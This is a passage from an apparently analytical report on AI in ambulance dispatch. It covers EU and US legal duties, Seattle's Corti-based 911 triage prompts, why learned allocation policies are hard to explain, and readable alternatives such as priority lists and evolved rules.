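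Under Article 26, the ambulance service, as deployer, must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor how the system performs. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the system makes or assists decisions about individual people, the service must tell them that it is using the system. The Act does not explain how to do this during an emergency call. A recorded announcement would delay the call by seconds, so a service would more likely rely on public notices, and whether those are enough is an open question. Under Article 27, a public ambulance service must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, unless the system falls under point 2.

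If the system contributes to a death, the provider must report it to the national authority within ten days of learning of it. The provider must also tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. Authorities can demand technical documentation and, under strict conditions, the source code.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person has the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article expressly excludes systems under point 2. A patient who waited longer for an ambulance could therefore use it,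 but a household that lost power because of an automated grid decision could not. The right depends on the same high-risk classification as the other duties, so it probably has little practical force before December 2027.

A service could meet this duty with a few plain sentences. For the two ambulances, it might write: "A computer program rated your call as less urgent. It recommended a vehicle nine minutes away, because the closer one was the only cover for the town centre. The dispatcher accepted this advice." The patient learns what the program did, what the decision depended on and who made it, and can dispute the urgency rating. Article 86 does not oblige the service to explain how the neural network works or to disclose its weights, its training data or the formula for expected cost.

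The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view of data protection law in February 2025. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used her data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. This rule applies to decisions made solely by automated means, so it would not normally cover a recommendation that a dispatcher really reviews.

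Even a non-technical explanation has to be true, and learned policies make that harder to ensure. A service with a readable policy can look up the main reasons for a decision, and researchers have proposed computer-evolved dispatch rules partly so that people can audit them. If the policy is a neural network, the service has to rely on a post hoc explanation, and the patient could not tell whether the letter about the town centre described how the decision was actually made.

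The wording also leaves doubt about who can use the right. Article 86 refers to a decision taken "on the basis of" the system's output, while the preamble refers to one based "mainly" on it. A service could reply that its dispatcher decided and the software only advised. The article does not specify whether relatives can ask on behalf of a patient who has died, though a family is most likely to want an answer after a death. It is also unclear whether a later caller in the town centre, who waited because A had gone elsewhere, was "subject to" the earlier decision.

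### US federal rules for high-impact AI

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 86 for ambulance dispatch. The main federal rules are in M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget on how federal agencies use AI. The memorandum defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that AI is high-impact when used for safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, such as emergency services and electrical grids.

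An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and keep a person accountable. Where appropriate, it must also give the people affected access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum gives them no separate right to an explanation. It binds only federal agencies, so it would probably cover a dispatch centre run by the National Park Service, but not a city fire department that buys its own software. Most American emergency calls go to state and local services, which operate under their own laws.

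### Seattle's 911 prompts

A service that adopts a tool without planning for such questions may be able to reconstruct very little, as Seattle shows. The city's fire department signed a data-sharing agreement in 2019 with Corti, a Danish company whose software analyses emergency calls. According to Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, the department at first used the AI only to check completed calls. Since December 2023, the AI has also analysed live medical calls. When it classes a call as suitable for a nurse line, a message prompts the dispatcher to transfer the caller to a call centre in Texas.

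The tool does not allocate units. Garcia (2022) explains in *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* that the department has separate dispatch software that recommends which types of unit to send. But the tool's prompts still influence who receives a scarce ambulance, because a caller who goes to the nurse line does not get one straight away and may wait hours for it. The department emphasises that dispatchers make the decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt.

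In late May 2026 the department confirmed to Beekman that it had not told callers about the AI or held any public review. A company press release on Business Wire had announced an earlier Corti triage product in Seattle, and The Urbanist mentioned a test of Corti on non-emergency calls in an article on the city's AI pilots. But a caller is unlikely to have learned from either that software was analysing the call and might prompt the dispatcher to transfer it.

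At the start, in 2019, a city technology officer warned the department that AI could worsen bias in life-or-death decisions. Her proposals included a plan to share details with the public, but they "apparently went almost nowhere", according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). In November 2026, EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reported that her memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, and that experts wanted the department to suspend the tool until it had completed a public evaluation. The published accounts do not show that the prompts have treated any group worse, but the department has not released the data needed to determine whether they have.

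Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise social justice concerns. The city never assessed Corti's call analysis under the ordinance. The Next Web reports, second-hand, that the department does not consider Corti surveillance because it neither stores call audio nor identifies callers. That is at least debatable, since Beekman reports that the company has trained the department's AI on residents' calls. The City Auditor's office did review the separate dispatch software as a surveillance technology in 2022.

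The city's own documents set a higher standard. City of Seattle's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Program* promises continuing accuracy checks that are auditable "to the greatest extent possible", and evaluation for discrimination. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (31 August 2026) covers a different Corti product, which transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. It does not cover the 911 prompts. Crews tell patients about the transcription product beforehand and do not use it if a patient objects. The software links each piece of medical information it extracts to the transcript, so crews can check it before copying it into the patient's record.

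The department had no measures of patient outcomes to share for the prompts. A 2024 Corti news release quoted its medical director as crediting the technology with a 50 per cent rise in transfers to the nurse line, which a department spokesperson later corrected to 32 per cent. Neither figure shows whether the nurse line was suitable for those callers. The prompts were also partly meant to make dispatchers more consistent in using the nurse line, but they did not.

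KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026) reported in September that fire chief Harold Scoggins acknowledged the department does not track diverted calls. He told the council that they are "now out of our system" and that tracking them is up to the ambulance contractor, American Medical Response, according to EMS1. In 2022 the department had exempted ambulances ordered by the nurse line from the contractor's time standards and tracking. That year Pamela Hogan, aged 71, waited more than ten hours after a dispatcher transferred her, and she later died. The AI prompts did not yet exist, so they played no part in her case. The city cannot tell whether her wait was unusual. Her estate's lawsuit was still in progress in June 2026, and the contractor later settled. A service that kept its logs for only six months, the EU Act's minimum, would have lost those from her call years earlier.

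Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Beekman that a person wrongly diverted from the 911 system "has a right to know how it happened". In the EU, the same tool would fall under point 5(d), and Article 86 would give that person a legal basis for asking how. Seattle officials are considering whether to track ambulance waits, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026). Those figures would show how long diverted callers wait, but an investigator trying to find out why a caller was diverted would also need to know whether a prompt appeared, which words in the call triggered it and what the dispatcher did next.

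## Why learned allocation policies are hard to explain

A dispatcher may want to know why a learned policy recommended B, and an investigator may ask the same question a year later. Some of the difficulties in answering them come from the allocation problem itself and would remain if people had written the policy by hand. Others come from fitting the policy to data.

### Incidents that have not happened

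In the two-ambulance example, B is the better choice because the service expects 0.5 life-threatening calls in the town centre while A is away. If such calls arrive independently of each other, the chance of at least one is 39 per cent. In the other 61 per cent of cases, nobody in the centre needs A, and the present caller waits five extra minutes without anyone benefiting. B is still better on average, but a dispatcher who has to defend a single decision usually can't point to a later caller who needed A.

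A model trained by imitation can learn a decision without the reason for it. The model that Rautenstrauß and Schiffer trained copies decisions that were computed with knowledge of every later call. On one training day, the best solution might have kept an ambulance in the centre because someone there would collapse twenty minutes later. The training example contains the situation at the time and the decision, but not the later collapse that justified it. From this, the model learns to keep an ambulance in the centre in similar situations.

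### Assignments that depend on each other

Suppose a second low-priority call comes in before the dispatcher has sent anyone. A is 5 minutes from the second caller and B is 20. A is the closest unit to both callers but can go to only one. If A goes to the first caller and B to the second, the callers wait 24 minutes in total. If the ambulances swap, the total is 14 minutes. The policy therefore still sends B to the first caller, but now because this shortens the total wait, which the first caller's details alone can't explain. Cover for the centre no longer matters, since both ambulances leave in either case.

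Placement involves many more of these dependencies. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Coordination for Emergency Responder Stationing* (Sivagnanam, Pettet and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy trained to place idle ambulances in Nashville. Within each region of the city, a neural network scores every ambulance for every waiting place. The network is a transformer, so the scores for one ambulance can depend on where the others are. A matching procedure then picks the set of assignments with the highest total score. It may send an ambulance to a place where that ambulance's own score is low if this allows better matches for the rest.

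Each waiting place in the Nashville model holds one ambulance, so moving one unit may force others to move. This makes a decision hard to explain, because someone has to work out the whole alternative arrangement before the operator can compare it with the one on the screen. The number of possible arrangements doesn't by itself make explanation hard. Nobody could compare all of the roughly 7.3 × 10²⁵ arrangements in the example by Pettet and colleagues with 20 units and 30 waiting places, but an operator needs a comparison with only the one or two alternatives they had in mind. A route planner also chooses from an enormous number of routes, and "the bridge is closed" is enough explanation for most drivers.

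### Rewards that stand in for need

Sivagnanam and colleagues trained their policy only to shorten response times, and Rautenstrauß and Schiffer designed theirs to minimize the mean response time. Under both objectives, a minute of waiting counts the same for a patient in cardiac arrest as for one with a sprained ankle.

A policy with such a reward would choose differently in the two-ambulance example. Without the tenfold weight, sending A means 4 minutes of delay for the present caller and another 4 (0.5 × 8) for later callers, a total of 8. The total for B is 9.4, so A is better. B becomes the better choice once a minute of delay for a life-threatening call counts about 1.4 times as much as a minute for the present one. "A is the only cover for the centre" is therefore only part of the reason for sending B. The other part is the tenfold weight, which somebody chose and the dispatcher can't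 see.

Response time is also an imperfect measure of what happens to patients. According to Guigues and colleagues, research links a faster response to survival after cardiac arrest, but studies of other emergencies often found no statistically significant relationship. For some patients the crew's skills matter more, so an advanced crew 20 minutes away may be better than a basic crew 10 minutes away. The outcomes that the Swedish risk score predicts also only approximate need.

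### Decisions spread over many weights

Rautenstrauß and Schiffer compared a linear model with a neural network. Both receive the distance to the caller and counts such as the number of idle ambulances nearby and of recent calls in the area. The linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. An analyst could read from it how much the score for sending A falls when one fewer ambulance is idle near A's station, and that amount would always be the same.

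The network passes sums of this kind through further layers, each of which applies a non-linear function, so the effect of a missing ambulance can depend on all the other inputs. It might be large after a busy hour and negligible after a quiet one. This flexibility helps the network capture real patterns, but no single weight represents cover for the centre. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer acknowledge that the network's decisions are typically harder to explain than the linear model's.

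The Nashville policy also has a higher-level network that decides how many ambulances each region gets. Measured response times were too noisy to train it well, so Sivagnanam and colleagues used estimates from the regional networks instead. To find out why an ambulance had moved from one region to another, an analyst would have to examine a network that learned from the outputs of other networks.

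### Conditions missing from the training data

Rautenstrauß and Schiffer took their 250 training situations from one week in October 2023 and tested the policies on the last two weeks of that month. The inputs describe vehicles, recent calls and distances, so a policy of this kind has no information about a football match that will end in ten minutes beside B's station. A dispatcher who knows about the match might expect 0.6 life-threatening calls there instead of 0.05. The total for B would then rise from 13 to 57, and A, at 44, would be the better choice. The policy would still return B, and the screen would not show that the evening was unusual.

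A policy can also reach unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes. If it learns only from perfectly run days, one poor decision can leave the fleet in a position that no training example covered, and more errors may follow. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer therefore created 80 of the 250 situations in one training set by first letting weaker policies run the fleet for a while. This improved the results with 25 ambulances but generally not with 50. Pettet and colleagues warn that learned policies can also struggle to adapt to failures nobody considered during training.

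### What learned policies gain

These difficulties matter mainly when learned policies outperform the rules they replace. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer simulated San Francisco's emergency calls with 50 ambulances, the number that matches the city's records, and with 25. Incidents averaged 37 between midnight and 6 am and 72 between noon and 6 pm. Both comparison policies always send the nearest idle ambulance. After each job, one policy returns the ambulance to a fixed home station, and the other sends it to the closest station.

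| Fleet and period | Cut in mean response time against return to a fixed station | Cut against return to the closest station |
|---|---|---|
| 25 ambulances, midnight to 6 am | 13.0% | 8.0% |
| 25 ambulances, noon to 6 pm | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| 50 ambulances, best results | up to 19% | up to 28% |

The figures for 25 ambulances come from the neural network trained on the mixed set of situations. The abstract reports a reduction of up to 30 per cent. With 50 ambulances, one learned policy, a linear model, was 8 per cent worse than one comparison policy and 4 per cent worse than the other.

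The gains were smallest when 25 ambulances were busy more than half the time, which left few idle vehicles to place. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer attribute much of the improvement to better waiting places, which shortened journeys especially in the quieter west and south of the city. They assumed ambulances drive in straight lines at 30 km/h. Neither comparison policy moves ambulances to fill gaps in cover as they open, so the results don't show how much of the gain a hand-written coverage formula could have achieved.

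In Nashville, Sivagnanam and colleagues compared their policy with tree search, which already plans ahead. Their policy reduced the average response time by 5 seconds when the city was divided into five regions and by 13 seconds when it was divided into seven. These gains are small, since responses averaged about 4.8 minutes. The policy's main advantage was that it made a decision in 0.22 seconds, while tree search took about three minutes.

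### The conflict between usefulness and explanation

These findings suggest that learned policies are hardest to explain where they are most useful. A learned policy adds value only when its decision differs from the one given by the rule operators already know, because otherwise they would send the same ambulance anyway. Operators have to give reasons tied to the case in front of them, but when the policy differs from the rule, its decision is based on a forecast summed over many possible futures, which is very hard to tie to a single case.

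A service can sometimes defend a dispatch decision by citing a general rule instead of a reason specific to the case. A dispatcher who follows the nearest-unit rule can say only that the service always sends the closest unit, and this is usually enough because anyone can check it. A service could defend keeping one ambulance in the centre on Saturday nights in the same way if it had announced that rule beforehand. A service that uses a neural network has no such rule to announce, so it has to defend each departure from the nearest-unit rule separately.

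In any single dispatch, the policy can add value only by departing from the rule. Its mistaken departures look the same on the screen as its useful ones, so operators need an explanation to tell them apart. Some departures need explaining more urgently than others. Much of the gain in San Francisco came from sending ambulances to different waiting places after a job, instead of back to base as usual. This doesn't pass over a caller, and the operator may have a few minutes to ask why. The Nashville policy never departs from nearest-unit dispatch.

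A departure isn't always based on a forecast of later incidents, either. Lin and colleagues' Hong Kong system sends a second ambulance because it might save the present patient time. Tonwe compared the Nigerian policy with a rule that picks the closest facility on the map. Among test incidents that any facility could reach, that rule found the fastest one 63 per cent of the time and added 17 minutes on average. The policy chooses another facility because it is quicker by road, though an ordinary route planner would have made the same choice.

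### Forecasts as reasons

An operator may also be able to give a forecast as a reason. "There is about a 40 per cent chance of a life-threatening call in the centre before A is back" is a good reason for sending B. Guigues and colleagues give the similar example of traffic accidents and penetrating injuries, which are more frequent in some parts of a city on Friday evenings. They also propose a measure of preparedness that reduces such forecasts to a single figure. For each station and each number of ambulances based there, it estimates the long-run penalty for calls that come in when no suitable ambulance is free. A service can calculate these figures in advance, so a display could show how much the penalty would rise if A left.

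This works well in the two-ambulance example because 40 of the 44 weighted minutes for A come from one place. Suppose instead that A's departure added 2 weighted minutes in each of 20 districts. The total would still be 44 and the policy would still send B, but no single district would explain the choice, since leaving one out would reduce the total only to 42. A faithful explanation would be that sending A slightly weakens cover in 20 districts, which a dispatcher could hardly check. The difficulty therefore depends more on whether a few places account for most of the expected weighted minutes than on whether the reason lies in the future. The studies from San Francisco and Nashville report average response times, which don't show how often a few places account for most of the total.

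A forecast that is easy to state can still be a poor basis for a decision. Pettet and colleagues divided Tennessee's interstate highways into short segments and time into four-hour periods, and found that more than 99 per cent of the segment-period combinations had no accident. When they used several forecasting models to place ambulances, the models that scored best on standard accuracy measures reduced response times less than some that scored worse. Guigues and colleagues report that Andersson and Värbrand's rule, which relies on an earlier measure of preparedness, can perform worse than sending the nearest unit.

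The conflict is real but narrower than argued. It is most severe when a service passes over a waiting caller to gain small benefits spread across many places.

### Misgraded calls

The case for B also depends on the service having graded the present call correctly. If the grade is right, sending B saves 31 weighted minutes, but if the caller is in mortal danger, it adds 14. Sending B therefore saves weighted minutes on average unless the chance that the call is life-threatening exceeds about 69 per cent. A policy that minimises expected weighted minutes would send B even if that chance were 60 per cent, and about six in ten such callers would then wait five extra minutes with their lives at risk.

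The loss is only 14 because the calculation subtracts the 36 weighted minutes saved for people who may never call from the caller's 50 extra weighted minutes. That trade-off may be right for the service as a whole, but it would be very hard to defend to the caller's family. An explanation about cover wouldn't help the dispatcher notice the error either, since A is the only cover for the centre whether the caller has a sprained ankle or a heart attack.

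*Patient-Aware Logistics in Emergency Medical Services* (Watzinger, 2026) used simulation to estimate how much misgrading calls matters across a whole service. The main experiments replayed emergency calls from 2023 in two parts of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, about 314,000 in the north and 113,000 in the south. The dispatch rules were hand-written, but they make the same trade-off as the policy in the example. They send the closest ambulance to the most urgent calls and let other callers wait longer, within limits, to keep ambulances near the next urgent call. With every call graded correctly, the most effective rule cut the median driving time to urgent calls in the north by 23 seconds, or 5.5 per cent, but increased driving times to other callers by considerably more.

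Watzinger then assumed that the service failed to recognise some urgent calls. When it recognised 90 per cent of them instead of all, the median driving time to urgent calls rose by 6.1 per cent in the north, enough to cancel the gain there, and by 5.2 per cent in the south. The driving time exceeded by only one urgent call in twenty rose much more, by 28.2 per cent in the north and 19.3 per cent in the south. Even when the service recognised 95 per cent of urgent calls, that driving time was significantly worse than under the nearest-unit rule. The median rises less because few patients are misgraded, but each of them may face the long drive that the rule being tested allows for minor calls.

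The simulation chose the misgraded calls at random. Real errors may be more common among callers who don't speak the local language well, so some groups could bear more of the harm. The opposite error, grading a minor call as urgent, mainly reduces the benefit, because the service then sends the nearest unit more often.

None of the original papers on the rules Watzinger compared examined what happens when calls are misgraded. A policy could allow for the chance of a wrong grade, as in the 69 per cent calculation, but the service would first have to know how often its grades are wrong. Agencies that say severity is almost impossible to judge from a call are unlikely to have that figure. A simpler precaution is to tighten the limit on how long less urgent callers may wait. Watzinger expects shorter drives to these callers to make the results less sensitive to misgrading, though the service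 would probably lose some of the gain for urgent patients.

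## Learning policies that people can read

A service can avoid some of these problems by limiting what the computer may learn. Developers can decide beforehand that the policy must be a list, a short formula or a few if-then lines, and the computer then looks for the best policy of that form. They do this instead of training a neural network and then trying to find out why it recommended B.

### Priority lists

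A priority list ranks the ambulances for one type of call, and the dispatcher sends the highest-ranked one that is free. The nearest-unit rule is a priority list with the ambulances ranked by distance. For the caller in the two-ambulance example, better lists would be:

| Call | Send first | Send if the first is busy |
|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening | A | B |
| Low-priority | B | A |

A dispatcher could keep these lists on a card, but they have a weakness when there is a third ambulance. Suppose C also waits in the town centre, 6 minutes from the low-priority caller, and either A or C can cover the centre alone. When all three are free, sending A results in 4 weighted minutes, sending C in 6 and sending B in 13. When C is busy, sending A results in 44 and sending B still results in 13. The best policy therefore sends A if C is free and B if C is busy.

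No ranked list can send A when all three are free and B when C is busy, because a list that sends A in the first case must rank A above B, so it also sends A in the second. The best available list is C, B, A, which loses 2 weighted minutes when all three are free and nothing when C is busy.

*A mixed-integer programming model for identifying intuitive ambulance dispatching policies* (Albert, 2022) shows how to compute the best lists for a whole service. It starts from a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The inputs are how often each type of call comes in at each location, how long each ambulance takes to handle it, and a reward for each pairing of ambulance and call. The state shows which ambulances are free and where the others are working.

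Without any restriction on the policy's form, the computer finds the values of y(s, w, j) that maximise the sum of r(s, w, j) × y(s, w, j). Here y is the proportion of time in which the system is in state s, a call of type w has come in and ambulance j responds, and r is the reward. The proportions must add up to one, and the system must enter each state as often as it leaves it. The solution gives the best ambulance for each state separately, so it may send different ambulances to the same type of patient in two situations that look equivalent to a dispatcher.

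To rule this out, Albert adds variables that can only be 0 or 1. The variable z(w, j, p) is 1 if ambulance j has rank p for calls of type w. Each ambulance gets one rank, and each rank gets one ambulance. Another constraint links the ranks to the decisions:

y(s, w, j) ≤ 1 − Σ z(w, k, p) + Σ z(w, j, q)

The first sum runs over the other free ambulances k, and the second over all ranks q above p. If another free ambulance holds rank p, ambulance j can go only if its own rank is higher. For example, if the list is C, B, A and C is busy, B holds rank 2, so the limit for A is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, while the limit for B is 1, and only B can go. The same z variables appear in the constraints for every state, so the ranking can't change between states. Standard software for mixed-integer programming (optimisation where some variables must be whole numbers) then finds the best lists.

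Albert tested the method on 125 small invented cases with four ambulances and four locations. The cases differed in the shape of the region, the number of calls and where the calls came from. In 83 of them, the best unrestricted policy was a set of priority lists. In the other 42, the best lists came within 0.66 per cent of the optimum, with an average gap of 0.12 per cent.

In one group of cases, 70 per cent of calls came from location 1. At the highest call rate, the dispatch order for minor calls there was 2, 4, 3, 1, so ambulance 1, stationed beside the caller, was the last choice. It was the first choice for serious calls at location 1 and the last for every other call in the region. Anyone can read this as "keep ambulance 1 for serious calls at location 1", although nobody had written that rule into the model.

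A list can also include an instruction to send nobody. Albert tried this for minor calls, assuming that a neighbouring service would take them. In the same group of cases, the instruction raised the total reward by 0.2 per cent at the lowest call rate and 17.7 per cent at the highest. The list then specifies how many ambulances to hold back, which dispatchers otherwise decide for themselves.

The method's main failing is that it doesn't scale. With five ambulances, the software usually failed to finish within two hours. When the time an ambulance spent on a call didn't depend on the location, the software handled 12 ambulances in about a minute but took more than two hours with 13. The model also assumes that ambulances always return to their home stations and that calls never wait in a queue.

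A large service with 100 zones and two grades of urgency would also need 200 lists. A dispatcher reads only one at a time, but an investigator who asks why ambulance 9 ranks third for minor calls in zone 17 would have to go back to the optimisation.

### Evolved dispatch rules

Genetic programming searches for formulas by a process modelled on natural selection. MacLachlan, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Emergency Medical Dispatch Policies via Genetic Programming*, worked with Wellington Free Ambulance in New Zealand to learn rules for five decisions:

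- whether to respond to a new call at once or put it in the queue
- which ambulance to send
- whether an ambulance that has just become free should take a waiting call
- which waiting call it should take
- which base it should return to if it takes none

MacLachlan and colleagues wanted readable rules mainly for audit. After a fatal decision, a service can ask the dispatcher how they reasoned, then improve its training and written rules. MacLachlan and colleagues see this as the primary value of human dispatchers. They argue that a method is incompatible with audit if people without technical expertise can neither understand nor adjust it. With a readable formula, an investigator can enter the figures from the night of the incident and see which term decided the result.

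The search needs a simulator and a set of measurements, such as the distance to the caller, the number of urgent calls waiting and the share of ambulances that are busy. Each formula combines measurements using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum, minimum and "if". The program starts with 1,024 random sets of formulas, runs each set through five simulated days and scores it by average response time, giving urgent calls more weight. It then favours the better sets, exchanges parts between them and makes random changes. After 51 generations, MacLachlan and colleagues tested the best set on 500 new days.

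For comparison, the researchers and the ambulance service wrote five rules by hand to approximate how its dispatchers decide. Under these rules, the nearest free ambulance goes to each call immediately, and each ambulance that becomes free takes a waiting call if there is one. The table shows average weighted response times on three synthetic data sets, where lower is better.

| Data set | Hand-made rules | Learning only whether to take a waiting call | Learning only which waiting call to take | Learning all five rules |
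|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, few urgent calls | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Middle, many urgent calls | 3.96 | 1.88 | 2.79 | 1.67 |
| Largest, many urgent calls | 3.80 | 1.46 | 2.26 | 1.17 |

On the largest data set, learning all five rules cut the score by 69 per cent. Much of the gain came from sometimes keeping a free ambulance in reserve while calls were waiting. Learning only which ambulance to send, the choice between A and B, did not improve the score. In more than 60 per cent of those decisions, there was no free ambulance to choose.

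A real service would probably gain less than the 69 per cent improvement. The data were synthetic, though the ambulance service helped to make them realistic. The hand-made rules also never keep an ambulance in reserve. MacLachlan and colleagues note that keeping one matches real practice, and some Swedish centres hold one back for urgent calls. Dispatchers may therefore already achieve part of the improvement.

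One of the best rules for newly free ambulances is easy to read when limited to crews with advanced skills: "If the vehicle can carry patients, take a waiting call when any urgent call is waiting. If it can't, do so only when another ambulance is also waiting for backup. Otherwise return to base." A duty manager would recognise this as a way to keep the more mobile vehicles in reserve.

Another successful rule, for choosing among waiting calls, ignores urgency. It is based on how many more ambulances a call needs, whether others are nearby and how long the job will take. MacLachlan and colleagues had not expected urgency to be left out, and suggest that the rule works by keeping the fleet available. A service would want to know about the omission before adopting the rule. Anyone who reads the formula can see it, whereas with a neural network someone would have to think of testing for it.

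But a formula can mislead its readers. Many of the evolved rules for newly free ambulances include the time until the ambulance is free, which is always zero in that situation. The term is apparently just a convenient way to write zero, but a reader could easily mistake it for a reason for the decision. The formulas can also be up to eight levels deep, which makes them hard to follow without simplification.

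Several evolved rules for deciding whether to respond at once did well in training but then failed, leaving crews at urgent calls without the transport ambulance they had requested. On one test set the average score was 29.04, against 2.85 for the hand-made rules, partly because unresolved emergencies add a heavy penalty to the score.

### A threshold for sending a second ambulance

The Hong Kong system for cardiac arrests follows a rule that fits in one sentence: it sends a second ambulance if that ambulance might arrive before the first by more than a set amount of time. The first ambulance can be late even when the dispatcher follows the best forecast. In one simulated incident, Google predicted journeys of 712 seconds from one depot and 802 from another, but they took 932 and 792 seconds.

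Lin and colleagues define the time a second ambulance might save as the "optimistic time gap":

gap = max over scenarios c of [time of the first ambulance in c − time of the fastest route in c]

A scenario is a set of travel times for every road segment in the area. The computer searches for the plausible scenario with the largest gap between the first ambulance's travel time and that of the fastest route from either depot. If the gap exceeds the limit, the second ambulance takes that fastest route.

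Lin and colleagues calculate the limit by dividing the burden of making another ambulance unavailable by the extra risk to the patient from each second of delay. In the two-ambulance example, suppose another crew is already on its way to a cardiac arrest, and the dispatcher is considering sending A as well. Sending A adds an expected 40 weighted minutes of delay for later calls, and each minute of delay for this patient counts as 10, so A should go only if it might save more than 4 minutes. Sending B adds an expected 4 weighted minutes, so its limit is 24 seconds. A dispatcher can follow this calculation, and a medical director can dispute the weights.

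The travel times are much harder to check. One neural network estimates the time for each road segment from the road's features, the weather and the date. Lin and colleagues trained it on cardiac arrest records from 2014 to 2023, which contain each journey's total time but not its route. Training therefore adjusts the segment times until the fastest route takes about as long as the recorded journey. A second network determines how far the scenarios may differ from these estimates. Neither network outputs a reason that a dispatcher could compare with what they know about the roads.

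Lin and colleagues tested the rule on 1,160 simulated journeys between two depots and the sites of past cardiac arrests. They measured how much later the first ambulance arrived than the best of three simulated routes would have allowed. Their own system suggested one of those three routes.

| Strategy | Average extra delay | Average extra delay in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| One ambulance, chosen by Google's forecast | 5.2 s | 79.8 s |
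| Second ambulance in half of cases, using Google's range of estimates | 3.5 s | 62.8 s |
| Second ambulance in half of cases, using the learned scenarios | 2.5 s | 43.3 s |
| Second ambulance in all cases, chosen by Google's forecast | 3.4 s | 60.9 s |

The two strategies that send a second ambulance in half of cases use nearly the same readable rule, so most of the difference between them comes from the forecasts and the resulting routes, which people can't read. The average savings are small because Google's forecast already led to the best route in most cases. The main benefit is avoiding rare long delays.

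An operator could also mistake the gap for the expected saving, when it is the largest plausible one. The policy may therefore send a second ambulance that will probably save no time. A faithful rationale would be "the second ambulance could arrive up to five minutes sooner" rather than "the second ambulance will save five minutes". The computation can also underestimate the gap, so the policy sometimes doesn't send a second ambulance when the rule as written would.

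### Distilling a trained policy

Developers who already have an unreadable policy can train a simple model to copy it, which is called distillation. The simple model usually can't copy every decision, so it has to get the important ones right.

Suppose sending A results in a total of 44 weighted minutes and sending B in 13, as in the original example. On a quiet morning, the totals might instead be 11 and 10. A copy that chooses A both times makes two errors, but the first adds 31 weighted minutes and the second adds only 1. Plain imitation, which matches the original policy's choices as often as possible, counts the two errors equally.

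Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, weight each choice by its advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Here Q is the return the trained policy expects from action a in state s, and V is the return it expects from following its own choices from that state on. Their program records the trained policy at work and then adjusts the simple model π to make this quantity as large as possible over the recorded states:

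Σ π(a|s) A(s, a) − η Σ [π(a|s) − π_E(a|s)]²

The first sum is larger when the copy favours actions with a high expected return. The second measures the difference between the copy's probabilities and those of the trained policy π_E, and η sets how much that difference counts. The result is a linear model with one weight for each input and action.

Dispoto and colleagues tested the method on two standard control problems and on financial trading, not on emergencies. In balancing a pole, where small errors quickly add up, weighting by advantage gave better and steadier results than plain imitation. Plain imitation was enough for the other control problem, driving a car out of a valley. In trading, the original policy used many inputs, but its copy relied mainly on two. The copy bought when buyers at the best price wanted more than sellers offered, and sold when the reverse was true. Dispoto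 and colleagues considered the copy's profit satisfactory compared with the original's, but they tested it only in a simulation without transaction costs.

Unlike a priority list, a linear copy of an ambulance policy could raise the score for A whenever C is free. But it would always raise the score by the same amount, and Dispoto and colleagues acknowledge that linear models may miss more complex patterns.

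Another method, VIPER, trains a decision tree to imitate the trained policy, and repeatedly queries that policy for its action in the situations the tree reaches. This helps the tree recover from its own mistakes, but the trained policy has to be available throughout. Dispoto and colleagues need only a fixed set of records, which may contain no examples of such mistakes.

Operators can read the policy that chose the ambulance only if the copy itself makes the recommendations. If the neural network still makes them, the copy is a post hoc explanation and will be wrong wherever it disagrees with the network.

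### Policies written as short programs

Developers can also have a computer search for a short program without first training a neural network. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) did this in *Scheduling That Speaks* for job-shop scheduling, deciding the order in which factory machines process jobs. Like emergency services, factories have to allocate limited resources and already have simple rules that staff know, though a factory can usually tolerate a poor decision more easily than an ambulance service can.

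The programs choose among five such rules, including "first in, first out". Each program is either a single rule or has the form "if this condition holds, use one program, otherwise use another". A condition multiplies five measurements by fixed weights, adds a constant and checks whether the total is above zero. The search makes random changes to the program's structure, then tries different weights for each new structure and keeps the version that finishes the jobs soonest. One result was:

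- If 1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST > 0, choose the job with the most work remaining.
- Otherwise, if −1.11 − 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO − 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST > 0, choose the job with the fewest operations remaining.
- Otherwise, choose the job with the shortest processing time.

AM is the share of machines that are free, and AO is the share of operations that are available. LD describes how evenly the load is balanced across the machines, JD does the same for the remaining time of the jobs, and ST for their shortest remaining operations.

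A supervisor can see which three rules the program uses and work out which one applies now, but would find it much harder to say what the conditions mean. Free machines count against the first rule and in favour of the second, and the program includes no explanation for this. The program is readable in that a person can trace it, but few people could summarise it in a sentence.

Hu and colleagues emphasise that people can edit the programs as well as read them. An ambulance service could use the same approach to choose between rules its dispatchers know, with a program such as "If fewer than three ambulances are free, follow the priority lists. Otherwise send the nearest unit." A medical director who thought three was too few could change it to four and test the new version in a simulator. Making such a specific change to a neural network would usually require more training, which might alter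 other decisions too.

### What simplicity costs

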